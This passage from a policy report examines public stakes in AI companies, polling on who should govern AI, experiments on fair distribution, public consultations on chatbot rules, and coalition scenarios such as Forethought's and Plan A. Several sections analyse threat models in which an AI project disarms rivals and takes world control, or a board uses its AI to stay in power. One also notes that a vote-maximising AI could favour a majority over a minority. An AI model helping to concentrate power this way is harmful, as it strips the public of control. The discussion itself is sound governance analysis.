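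Companies may see a public stake as cheap insurance. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested that Altman might want to win over the government or the public. If giving away 5 per cent of its stock spared OpenAI a rule that would have cut its value by 10 per cent, its shareholders would be better off. The public could still benefit from a stake offered for these reasons, but the companies' motives are a reason to settle the safety rules before negotiating over stock.

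The case for public ownership is that it gives the public leverage that taxes don't. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends", which they think critics overlook. A tax collects money after a company has made its decisions, while a shareholder with half the votes can influence those decisions beforehand, including many that no law covers, such as whether to design a product to replace nurses or assist them.

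Regulation like Amodei's also gives the public leverage before a product comes out. But a regulator has to apply written rules and give reasons, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, while a large shareholder can object to a plan just because it thinks the plan is bad. That makes ownership more flexible but easier to abuse. Ownership suits commercial choices better than safety decisions, where the same rule should bind every company whether or not the public owns part of it.

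Analysts who spoke to The Center Square expected the Sanders bill to drive companies overseas. Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would still count as American if it kept mostly the same owners, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it still did substantial business there. That might keep existing companies from leaving, but it wouldn't stop founders from starting new ones in other countries.

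### How a government differs from its voters

Voters would have only indirect control under Sanders's plan, which he says would let the American people decide. They would elect a president and members of Congress, who would choose the commissioners. The commissioners would choose company directors, who would vote on a company's plans. A nurse who disliked the commission's vote on hospital robots could not remove a commissioner. She could vote for different politicians, but she would have to weigh that issue against taxes, immigration and the candidates' other disagreements.

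Some of this distance is deliberate. A five-year term protects a commissioner from an angry public as well as from an angry president. If voters could dismiss her at once, she might spend the fund's money to please them before an election. Publishing her votes helps because people can at least see what she did.

Lobbying widens the gap between voters and the government. Half of OpenAI is worth about $425 billion, so its owners could rationally spend billions of dollars to defeat the Sanders bill. The average American stands to gain perhaps $1,000 a year and has little reason to spend much time supporting it. Sanders told reporters that talks with executives were harder because the companies could spend money against their opponents in elections. Voters still decide elections, but the companies help determine which candidates can afford to reach them. A political group backed by OpenAI's president,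 Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic has since given $20 million to a group on the other side.

Politicians also have short terms (two years in the House), while a fund is supposed to last for generations. If voters wanted more money during a recession, Congress could pass another law to raise the 5 per cent limit or let the fund sell stock. The people who would lose most from an empty fund might be too young to vote, or not yet born.

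The gap can be widest in an emergency, when the president may act alone. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to fill certain government orders before other customers' orders. Other laws give presidents extra powers once they declare a national emergency, and Congress can end the emergency against the president's wishes only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019, majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto.

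Amodei shares the worry that automated forces would obey a leader's illegal orders. He would make autonomous weapons subject to courts and laws as well as to commanders, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and would ban their use inside the country. He also wants anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, to have AI at least as capable as the government's. These proposals would do more than a stake in OpenAI to keep voters in charge of the government, because a president who could ignore a court could also ignore the commission's votes.

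### People outside the electorate

The Sanders bill declares that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but the payments are only for the American people. About 96 per cent of humanity lives outside the United States, including many of the writers and programmers whose work the companies used to train their models. If Congress divided the same $350 billion among everyone alive, each person would receive about $43 a year. That is two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, but few members of Congress would win re-election after cutting their voters' payments from $1,000 to $43.

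Foreigners would have no say either. None of the commission's seven seats represents them, and its duty to promote worker welfare could work against them. Suppose a company could automate either its customers' call centres in Ohio or those in Manila. An American commissioner carrying out that duty would try to protect the jobs in Ohio.

People abroad could lose property as well as work. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has owned more than 1 per cent of Nvidia in recent years. Under the Sanders bill, Norwegians would lose half their share of Nvidia's AI business to a fund that pays Americans, and they would have no vote on the bill.

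More than 20 million US residents can't vote in federal elections because they are not citizens. The bill promises a decent standard of living to "every man, woman and child in the United States", so many of these noncitizens might receive money from the fund without being able to vote for the politicians who control it.

Other governments can tax or restrict what AI companies sell in their countries, but they may lack the bargaining power to keep doing so. Canada passed a tax on the local revenue of large technology companies, many of them American, but dropped it in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canadians could not vote for the president whose decision forced their elected government to give way.

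Amodei is the only American proposer who says much about other countries. He wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and the economic benefits of AI, help developing countries, and coordinate support for people who lose their jobs. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so a worker in Manila who lost her job to AI would need the Philippine government to join the coalition and bargain for her. American voters and officials would still decide how much to tax the American companies that had replaced her.

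## Surveys, experiments and public consultations

In May 2026, 78.4 per cent of American adults felt they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI, according to *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a page of results from the polling firm Verasight. Pollsters have also asked who should have that say and who should own AI companies. Experimenters have let people divide real money, and a few AI companies have invited the public to suggest rules for their models.

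### Half the stock for the public

In July 2026 news outlets reported that 69 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund, as the Sanders bill would require. The figure came from a Verasight survey. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 1,690 adults were surveyed on 18 and 19 June, but the firm's write-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), gives the dates as 18 to 29 June. If the earlier dates are right, most respondents answered within a day of the bill's introduction and had probably heard little argument about it.

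Verasight split its sample at random. It told 849 people that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". The other 841 read the same sentence with Bernie Sanders's name in it.

| Answer | "A Senator" | Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
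| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Sanders wrote that 69 per cent of Americans supported "my bill", Webull reports, but that figure comes from the version of the question that did not name him. In that version, 82 per cent of Democrats, 77 per cent of independents and 59 per cent of Republicans supported the bill. With his name attached, overall support was 64 per cent. Each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points, so the five-point difference could be chance. Republican support fell further, to 48 per cent.

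Most of the supporters were only somewhat in favour, and the question had no "not sure" option. Verasight did offer that option when it asked, in the same survey, who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 35 per cent chose it. If 35 per cent of supporters and 35 per cent of opponents had also chosen it on the stock question, support would have been about 45 per cent.

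The question also didn't mention who would vote the stock, which matters more to Sanders than the $1,000 payment. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he called half the representation at every major AI company "the more important point". The poll is decent evidence that Americans want a share of AI companies, but it doesn't show whether they want seven commissioners to help run them.

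### Other wordings, other answers

Earlier polls about public ownership, none of them about AI, got very different results. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked voters about a sovereign wealth fund "owned by the federal government". *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (Napolitan News Service, 2025) reports a poll from that August on whether the government should take large stakes in private companies. The same month, The Washington Times (2025) reported on a poll about companies that matter to national security and receive taxpayers' money.

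| What pollsters asked about | Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI companies' stock in a fund "owned by the American public" | June 2026 | 69% | 32% |
| A fund "owned by the federal government" | February 2025 | 36% | 37% |
| A significant federal stake in a private company | August 2025 | 23% | 56% |
| A government stake in national-security firms that get taxpayers' money | August 2025 | 62% | Not reported |

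In the February 2025 poll, 27 per cent weren't sure. Among those who took a side, 49 per cent were in favour, still 20 points below the AI result. Opinion may have changed in the sixteen months between the polls, and AI companies would have to pay for the whole AI fund, whereas they wouldn't for an ordinary one. "The American public" probably also sounds better than "the federal government", although the government would run either fund. Only 10 per cent of voters in the February 2025 poll could correctly say what a sovereign wealth fund was.

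The two August polls differ even more. People seem much more willing to accept a public stake when they hear that the public has already paid for something. They might respond similarly to an AI company that trained its models on the public's writing, but neither poll tested that.

*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports on polling for CSAIP, a group that works on sharing AI's gains. Pollsters showed people short arguments for and against 79 economic policies, then made them choose a side. After the arguments, 61 policies still had more supporters than opponents. Measures such as job retraining did significantly better than taxes, income support or new forms of ownership. Americans seem to want the government to do a lot about AI and the economy, but they prefer other approaches to public ownership.

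Cash payments are more popular. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could tick any policies they would ask politicians to adopt. A tax on AI to fund a dividend came first, though only 39.9 per cent ticked it.

### Whom Americans would put in charge

Far more Americans want the government to decide on AI safety than want companies to. AIPI (2026), a think tank that favours regulation, told 1,007 likely voters that some people think companies should set safety standards because they understand the technology best, while others think the risks to the public call for a stronger government role. Afterwards, 62 per cent chose government-led standards and 24 per cent chose company-led ones. Among voters under 35, the split was 49 to 35 per cent. In Verasight's June survey, 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes and 15 per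 cent wanted the companies to.

This is partly because people distrust the companies. In Verasight's survey, 9 per cent of respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 per cent of voters now consider big technology companies a greater threat to the country than big government, up from 35 per cent in 2019.

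People don't trust politicians much either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle AI better.

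Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. In a Pew Research Center survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Mahoning Matters. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) notes that this reverses the parties' earlier positions. But when Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute, 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans chose the government. Many Democrats evidently think the decision belongs to the government even under a president they dislike.

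Many people would keep the decision away from party politics. A Harvard and Harris poll found that 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, as MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Respondents may have had safety in mind, which scientists can help with, so the survey is weaker evidence that people would want scientists to divide up the income from AI.

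Campaign groups paid for several of these polls, including the Future of Life Institute, which wants much stricter limits on AI, and some of the questions reflect this. In a poll published by Climate Power (2026), an environmental group, 69 per cent agreed that a few technology firms shouldn't control AI's development and use on their own. Few people would object to that statement. But researchers who aren't campaigning get similar results on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The University of Maryland presented respondents with arguments on both sides before asking for their opinion, and 79 per cent still wanted the government to test AI systems that make important decisions about people, compared with 81 per cent in 2024.

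### Views from other countries

People outside the United States have less reason to be content with a decision by American officials. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government and 53 per cent trusted the European Union, but only 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent China, the two countries with the leading AI companies. Trust in people's own governments ranged from 89 per cent in India to well under half in some other countries.

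No large international poll has asked how to divide the income from AI, but economists have asked about sharing other wealth. In *Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (2025), Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch asked Americans and Europeans about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Polluters would pay for permits, and the money would give every adult on Earth about $30 a month. The researchers told respondents that typical Americans and western Europeans would lose money under the plan. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans still supported it.

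The researchers worried that people were trying to look generous, so they also gave them lists of policies and asked only how many they supported, not which ones. Some lists included the global plan and others didn't, so the difference in the average count showed how many people supported the plan without anyone having to reveal their own opinion. Support was about the same as when people were asked directly. This suggests that voters in rich countries are less hostile to paying foreigners than their politicians assume, although people who agree to a plan in a survey don't have to pay for it.

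### Support for strong leaders and military rule

A vote by everyone alive would include many people who like the idea of a ruler with unchecked power. In 2023 Pew asked more than 30,000 people in 24 countries whether each of several systems would be a good way to govern their country, and people could approve of as many as they liked.

| System | Median who called it good |
|---|---|
| Elected representatives make the laws | 77% |
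| Citizens vote directly on major issues | 70% |
| Experts make decisions | 58% |
| A strong leader decides without interference from parliament or courts | 26% |
| The military rules | 15% |

MacAskill and Hadshar of Forethought cite a 24-country Pew survey when they argue for a coalition of democracies. They say 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an international AI project. The 64 per cent differs from Pew's own figure, which is that 31 per cent of people in the median country approved of at least one of the two. Pew publishes no figure for likely members of an AI project, so Forethought must have calculated its 31 per cent itself, and the match with Pew's median is probably a coincidence.

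The 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population. About four in ten people in the 24 countries live in India, where 67 per cent approved of a strong leader and 72 per cent of military rule. Pew's median counts India as one country among 24. Weighting by population is reasonable for predicting a global ballot, since each person would have one vote, but it makes the result depend heavily on India. The survey also left out China, so neither figure describes the whole world.

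Many of the people who approved of a strong leader also approved of representative democracy, so their survey answers don't necessarily mean they would vote to abolish elections. Still, the answers are a reason to protect a global electorate's ability to vote in the future, for example with a rule that no majority can hand over power permanently.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

People who answer surveys already know whether they are rich. The philosopher John Rawls proposed instead imagining people who don't know what place they will have in society. He argued that they would choose to make the worst-off people as well off as possible, in case they were among them. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with real money and described the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992).

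The experimenters put people, mostly students, in groups of five and taught them four principles the group could choose from: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. If all five agreed on a principle, the experimenters used it to pick a set of incomes, then randomly assigned each person one of those incomes and paid them in proportion to it.

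The principles can lead to quite different societies. Suppose a group must choose among these, with five equally likely incomes in each:

| | Incomes ($ thousands) | Average | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 40 | People who want the highest average |
| Society B | 15, 22, 30, 43, 70 | 36 | People who want the highest average with a minimum of 15 |
| Society C | 18, 20, 22, 25, 30 | 23 | People who want the highest minimum |

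Of 81 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland, 63 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten chose to maximize the average alone, seven chose to limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, and one chose Rawls's principle of making the lowest income as high as possible. Most groups wanted protection from poverty but wouldn't give up much average income to raise the minimum further.

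In a later version, the participants earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes, and the group's rule then redistributed some of the money. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found signs that people worked better under a rule they had helped to choose than under one the experimenters had imposed. Their results suggest that people can care about having a say, apart from the share they get.

The experiment suggests a generous basic income funded by taxing AI, with the owners keeping much of the rest. But each group member had a veto, and nobody knew who would be rich. In a negotiation about AI, the companies' owners would know who they are. Other people know less about their prospects. A lawyer, for example, can't be sure whether she will lose her job before a plumber does. If that uncertainty makes people more willing to guarantee a minimum income, it would be easier to agree on one before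 transformative AI arrives than afterwards.

### Voting on a rule that an AI designed

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked whether an AI could design a redistribution rule that people would vote for. The work predates ChatGPT and used small neural networks trained for a single game, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

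Four players each received some coins, and usually one got more than the others. Each player chose how many to put into a common fund, the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players. Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while three players have two coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three rules that people had devised would divide it like this:

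| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then had another network try millions of rules on these simulated players and keep the one that won the most votes. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a further round that counted towards their pay. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three rules. It resembled the third one, but it gave players very little back unless they contributed about half of their coins. Rich players therefore couldn't keep their coins and live off the others' contributions.

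Koster and colleagues gave the AI the goal of winning votes, and recognised that such a system could learn to please a majority at a minority's expense. The players voted on the final choice between two rules, but the researchers chose the AI's goal and the rival rules it would face.

A 2025 follow-up by Koster and colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, tested an AI that handed out resources, which players could keep or partly return to a shared pool. The AI aimed to maximize the total return rather than votes. It learned to give less for a while to players who returned nothing, which left the group with more to share and a more equal division. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the AI's. People may want to understand a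 rule as well as profit from it, which would be a problem for any plan to let a very capable AI divide the world's income in ways nobody can follow.

### Consultations about how models behave

AI companies have also consulted the public, but on rules for chatbots rather than on how to distribute wealth. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles that developers use to train it. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on one another's suggestions online and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The organisers grouped people who voted alike and kept the statements popular in every group.

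About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained a small research model on this constitution and found the model less biased than a comparison model and about equally capable. The public's constitution did not bind Anthropic, which kept its own for the chatbot it sold.

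Participants agreed least on the questions closest to distribution. One proposed principle was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the groups, so the organisers left both out. The method finds principles that nearly everyone can accept, so it works well for deciding how a chatbot should treat its users, but it might help little in deciding how much of its profits a company should give away.

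In 2025, OpenAI ran a similar exercise, which it called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries compared possible answers to sensitive questions and explained which they preferred. OpenAI checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI's staff considered changing the document. They made the final decisions, adopting some changes and rejecting or postponing others.

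A company can offer people a binding vote but set a turnout threshold that they will almost certainly never reach. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies and promised to obey the result if 30 per cent of them took part. In November 2012 it proposed ending this system, and users voted on the proposal the next month. About 88 per cent of the roughly 670,000 voters opposed the change, but Facebook had a billion users, so around 300 million would have had to vote for the result to be binding. Facebook abolished the votes.

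A small panel can decide how to give away money if the owner gives up control of it. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress, asked 50 people, chosen at random to reflect the country's population, to give away €25 million of her inheritance. They met over six weekends, heard from experts and divided the money among 77 organisations. Engelhorn had no veto. An AI company could do the same with its charitable fund, though a panel drawn from many countries would be harder to organise, and the public would still depend on the company to provide the money.

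### From an answer to a vote

Opinion polls are useful evidence about which arrangements people would accept. If only 15 to 24 per cent of Americans want AI companies to have the final say on safety, a company that decided who got the income from AI would probably face a lot of resistance. But public acceptance doesn't make an arrangement legitimate. A majority of Americans might accept a fund that paid nothing to foreigners whose jobs the companies had automated, and those foreigners would still have a reasonable complaint.

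Polls are much less useful for predicting what voters would do with power. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so a politician could ignore their views on AI without losing many votes.

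The poll was for a group started by Alex Bores, a New York politician. He had already run for Congress on a plan to tax AI and pay Americans a dividend, described in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Two AI companies spent $27 million on the race, with groups on both sides, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. His loss is weak evidence that voters opposed the dividend, because Lasher also promised to stand up to the companies over jobs, and voters in one part of Manhattan had many other issues to consider.

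Switzerland has held referendums on redistribution. In June 2016 voters rejected a basic income by 77 to 23 per cent, two months after a survey across the European Union found that 64 per cent of people would vote for one. In November 2025 Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs by 78 to 22 per cent, though only about 2,500 people were rich enough to be affected. Opponents had warned that the rich would leave and the country would lose the taxes they paid.

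Goldstein and Salib expect voters to expropriate or heavily regulate an AI company that owns too much. In 2025, Swiss voters turned down a similar chance to take money from a rich few. Most of them had jobs, however, which left them free to worry about driving the rich away. Voters without wages might decide differently, but people polled today can only guess how they would vote in that situation.

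## Scenarios for coalitions of countries and the division of space

Some writers have worked out step by step how countries might share control of transformative AI, and then of space. They have no polls to draw on about how to divide up other solar systems, and no past windfall came close in size. Working through a scenario can show whether a proposal is coherent. If a plan needs China's leaders to sign a treaty, for example, the writer has to explain what those leaders would gain, and readers who know China can point out mistakes.

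Even a coherent plan may be unlikely to work. If it has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is about 11 per cent. But Mowshowitz points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that some unlikely things happen, so a scenario without any would be even less likely.

### How an AI project could become a government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project whose AI reliably does what its governing board wants. If this AI quickly led to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, the project might automate 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from developing a rival system. It could also take the resources of space before anyone else. The board might choose to give power back, for example by releasing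 the AI for anyone to copy, but nobody could force it to.

How likely an AI project is to end up governing the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs from outsiders. Countries that make essential chip equipment could withhold it until the project let them in, and a nuclear power could threaten war. Such threats would work less well against a coalition, which could include the whole chip supply chain. A coalition is therefore more likely than a single country to end up governing the world. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition anyway, because if one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But if all the data centres were in the United States and American officials controlled them, the other members' votes might have little effect in a crisis.

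MacAskill and Hadshar would admit only democracies to a coalition. Global democratic control would require the United States to give up a lot of power, so insisting on it might lead the US to build AGI alone. They also worry that a global electorate might favour authoritarian rule, though the survey figure they cite probably depends heavily on India. They hold these views weakly, and argue only that the possibility of a world government counts in favour of such a coalition.

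Excluded countries might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the data centres. Forethought therefore proposes that the coalition promise them major benefits and respect for their sovereignty, but little formal power. The coalition might break this promise once nobody could enforce it, as a rich elite might break its promise to the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the coalition if it gave them something they could keep, such as advanced chips on their own territory.

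### A government with an end date

MacAskill and Hadshar want the coalition's first agreement to be temporary, because designing a government for a world with superintelligence is very hard and people would do it better with more time to think and help from AI. Members would promise at the start to renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* also suggests reauthorisation clauses, which require members to renew an institution explicitly after a set period.

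A deadline does little unless the agreement also settles what happens if the talks fail. If the old rules continue, members who like them can stall. If the rules lapse, even a small member can threaten to let the talks fail, which would leave nobody with legal authority over the world's most powerful machines. A safer default might be to freeze the project, so that it could keep hospitals and power grids running but not train new models or launch spacecraft.

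The developers would also have to design the AI to stop taking the board's orders when the board's term ended. Otherwise a board that wanted to stay in office could tell the AI that the deadline had moved. Intelsat never posed this problem, because its managers couldn't use a satellite network to stay in office by force.

### Fixed votes and growing populations

Each coalition member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small countries wouldn't get far more than their share. MacAskill and Hadshar want the votes fixed so that no country can gain power by adding digital citizens, or children grown in artificial wombs and raised by robots.

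Suppose a coalition has two members, with populations of 340 million and 60 million, and the smaller one's population grows tenfold to 600 million.

| Voting rule | Larger country, before | Smaller country, before | Larger country, after | Smaller country, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 85% | 15% | 36% | 64% |
| Votes fixed by starting population | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| One vote per country | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

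With one vote per person, the smaller country takes control by growing its population. Fixing each country's votes prevents this, but each citizen of the smaller country ends up with a tenth of the voting power of a citizen of the larger one. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this tension.

How unfair that is depends on who the 540 million new people are. If they are copies someone made of one loyal digital citizen, fixed votes have stopped a takeover. If they are ordinary children who have grown up, each has as good a claim to a vote as anyone else.

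Fixed votes also protect only the other country. Newcomers outnumber the smaller country's original population nine to one, so they could decide how it casts its 15 per cent of the vote. The coalition would still need common rules on who counts as a citizen.

A compromise would be to let voting weights change slowly. If a member's share of the votes could rise by no more than a tenth of its current level at each review, with reviews every ten years, the smaller country would need about 130 years to get from 15 per cent to a majority, which would give the other members plenty of time to notice and object.

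The majority required for a decision can matter more than how votes are weighted. With 85 per cent of the votes, the larger country wins every simple-majority vote, so the smaller one can't change the outcome. If decisions needed 90 per cent, each country would have a veto.

### Whether counting heads measures diversity

Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a democratic coalition would add much more moral diversity than expanding that coalition to all of humanity. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Going from 100 million to about 8.2 billion multiplies it by 82, or just under two orders. MacAskill and Hadshar call the second step "only an order of magnitude" because they assume a coalition of hundreds of millions of people.

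The arithmetic is right, but diversity of values doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people. Suppose humanity has 20 moral outlooks, each with the same number of followers. A single ruler holds one of them, while 100 people chosen at random from the whole world would have about a 90% chance of including all 20. Going from one person to 100 would then bring nearly all the diversity, and the next six orders of magnitude would add almost nothing.

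A coalition of democracies isn't a random sample, though. Suppose eight of the 20 outlooks are common only in countries outside it. Adding more people from the member countries would leave the number of outlooks included at 12, while adding the rest of the world would raise it to 20. A coalition without India, Indonesia or any African country would include few of the world's Hindus and Muslims.

The voting rule also affects how much diversity matters. People who share an outlook and cast 5 per cent of the votes may get nothing under majority rule, whether the electorate has 100 million people or eight billion. They would do better under a rule that gave each group some resources to use in its own way.

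MacAskill and Hadshar are writing here about how well the long-term future goes. In terms of fairness to people alive now, the last step looks much bigger, because 100 million people are little more than 1 per cent of humanity. A better reason to think the step away from one ruler matters most is that an electorate can remove a bad leader, while nobody may be able to remove a dictator with an automated army.

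### Plan A's deal between the United States and China

*AI 2040: Plan A* starts with two rivals rather than a group of allies. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026, and Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports their view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

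Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s, an American president proposes a joint system for controlling AI, and China agrees. The two countries send new chips to data centres that both can inspect, and they track down about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. From the early 2030s they jointly raise the limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use AIs at that level to work out how to make more advanced ones safe. Around 2040, before superintelligence is developed, they hand control of nuclear weapons to AI systems they trust, while people continue to make policy.

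The missing 1.5 per cent of chips limits how long the pause can last. The planners estimate that a secret project using these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the two countries must finish their work before then.

Americans each get a dividend of $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million a year by 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. Other countries get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and some of the wealth. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". About 6.5 billion people would live in these countries and have hardly any say in the decisions. Of the 1.75 billion people in the two countries that decide, only the Americans could vote their government out.

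Under the AI Futures Project's plan, countries would settle disputes by a vote weighted by bargaining power, and would ban a training method if a majority considered it unsafe. A critic objects that real agreements limit what strong parties can do, whereas this one only gives them better information when they use their strength. The AI Futures Project replied that its team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design.

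Forethought's fixed votes are one alternative to Plan A, under which a country could gain bargaining power, and therefore votes, by building more data centres. But if fixed votes no longer matched the members' real power, the strongest members might ignore the votes or leave. Plan A avoids this mismatch by making votes depend on power, which is the feature the critic dislikes.

Other readers questioned whether the main parties would act as they do in the scenario. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario models the American president, Congress and company heads separately but treats China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich might still weaken the leaders who had to sign it. Another commenter replied that without a deal, China's leaders would lose the race to the United States, and perhaps their power or their lives. This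 makes their consent more plausible, provided they believe that they are losing and that superintelligence is coming.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why the American government doesn't simply take over the AI companies in the scenario. Voters who feared AI and disliked the companies might well prefer a candidate who promised a takeover to one who promised joint inspections with China. If that candidate won, the companies would lose their say early, and China would be negotiating with an administration that owned the technology it was trying to limit.

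Séb Krier, a co-author of *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, objected that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. The team rejected this objection in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Alexander describes the scenario as a minimum standard for other proposals, and says that politicians who want to ban data centres or fund job retraining should explain where their policy leads and whether the result would be better than Plan A.

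### How Plan A would divide space

The scenario covers space in an epilogue and a supplement. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team took this material out of the main text because policymakers might find auctions of galaxies too strange. According to the scenario's critics, delegates with superintelligent advisers negotiate a treaty, and people receive claims to parts of space that they can sell for property on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The critics also say that about a tenth of the resources goes to people who have behaved altruistically. The supplement also mentions the possibility of releasing space in stages, with a tenth now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium.

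If people could eventually reach 20 billion galaxies, an equal division among eight billion people would give each person two and a half. If only a tenth of the galaxies were available at first, each person would still get a quarter of one, which could mean tens of billions of stars. People alive today could therefore take a very generous share and still leave nine-tenths for later. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a plan would have to promise living people the whole universe to win their support.

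The reserve for altruists looks harder to justify. A tenth of 20 billion galaxies is two billion, so if a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies from the reserve, compared with the 2.25 that everyone would get from the rest. Whoever chose the million would have enormous power, and people would have a strong reason to fake generosity to be chosen. Using the reserve for public purposes instead of personal rewards would remove much of that reason, but someone would still have to choose the purposes.

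How much sales would concentrate ownership depends on the price. A commenter on another copy of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If all the world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, buying half of eight billion claims at $60,000 each would take nearly half of that wealth. At $100 each, it would take $400 billion, which a few of the richest people could afford together.

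People with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would have less need to sell their claims than the Russians who sold their vouchers. But they might still sell cheaply if they doubted that anyone would honour the claims.

The same discussion also raised the concern that some owners might use their part of space to impose a religion or ideology on everyone born there. One participant trusted in rules against slavery and torture, perhaps with a right to leave, and expected dogmas to change over thousands of years anyway. Wei Dai replied that believers could tell their AI to keep them faithful, and that others might do the same to prove their loyalty. A right to leave would also do little for children if AI tutors made sure they never wanted to leave.

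### The objection that trade would make inequality permanent

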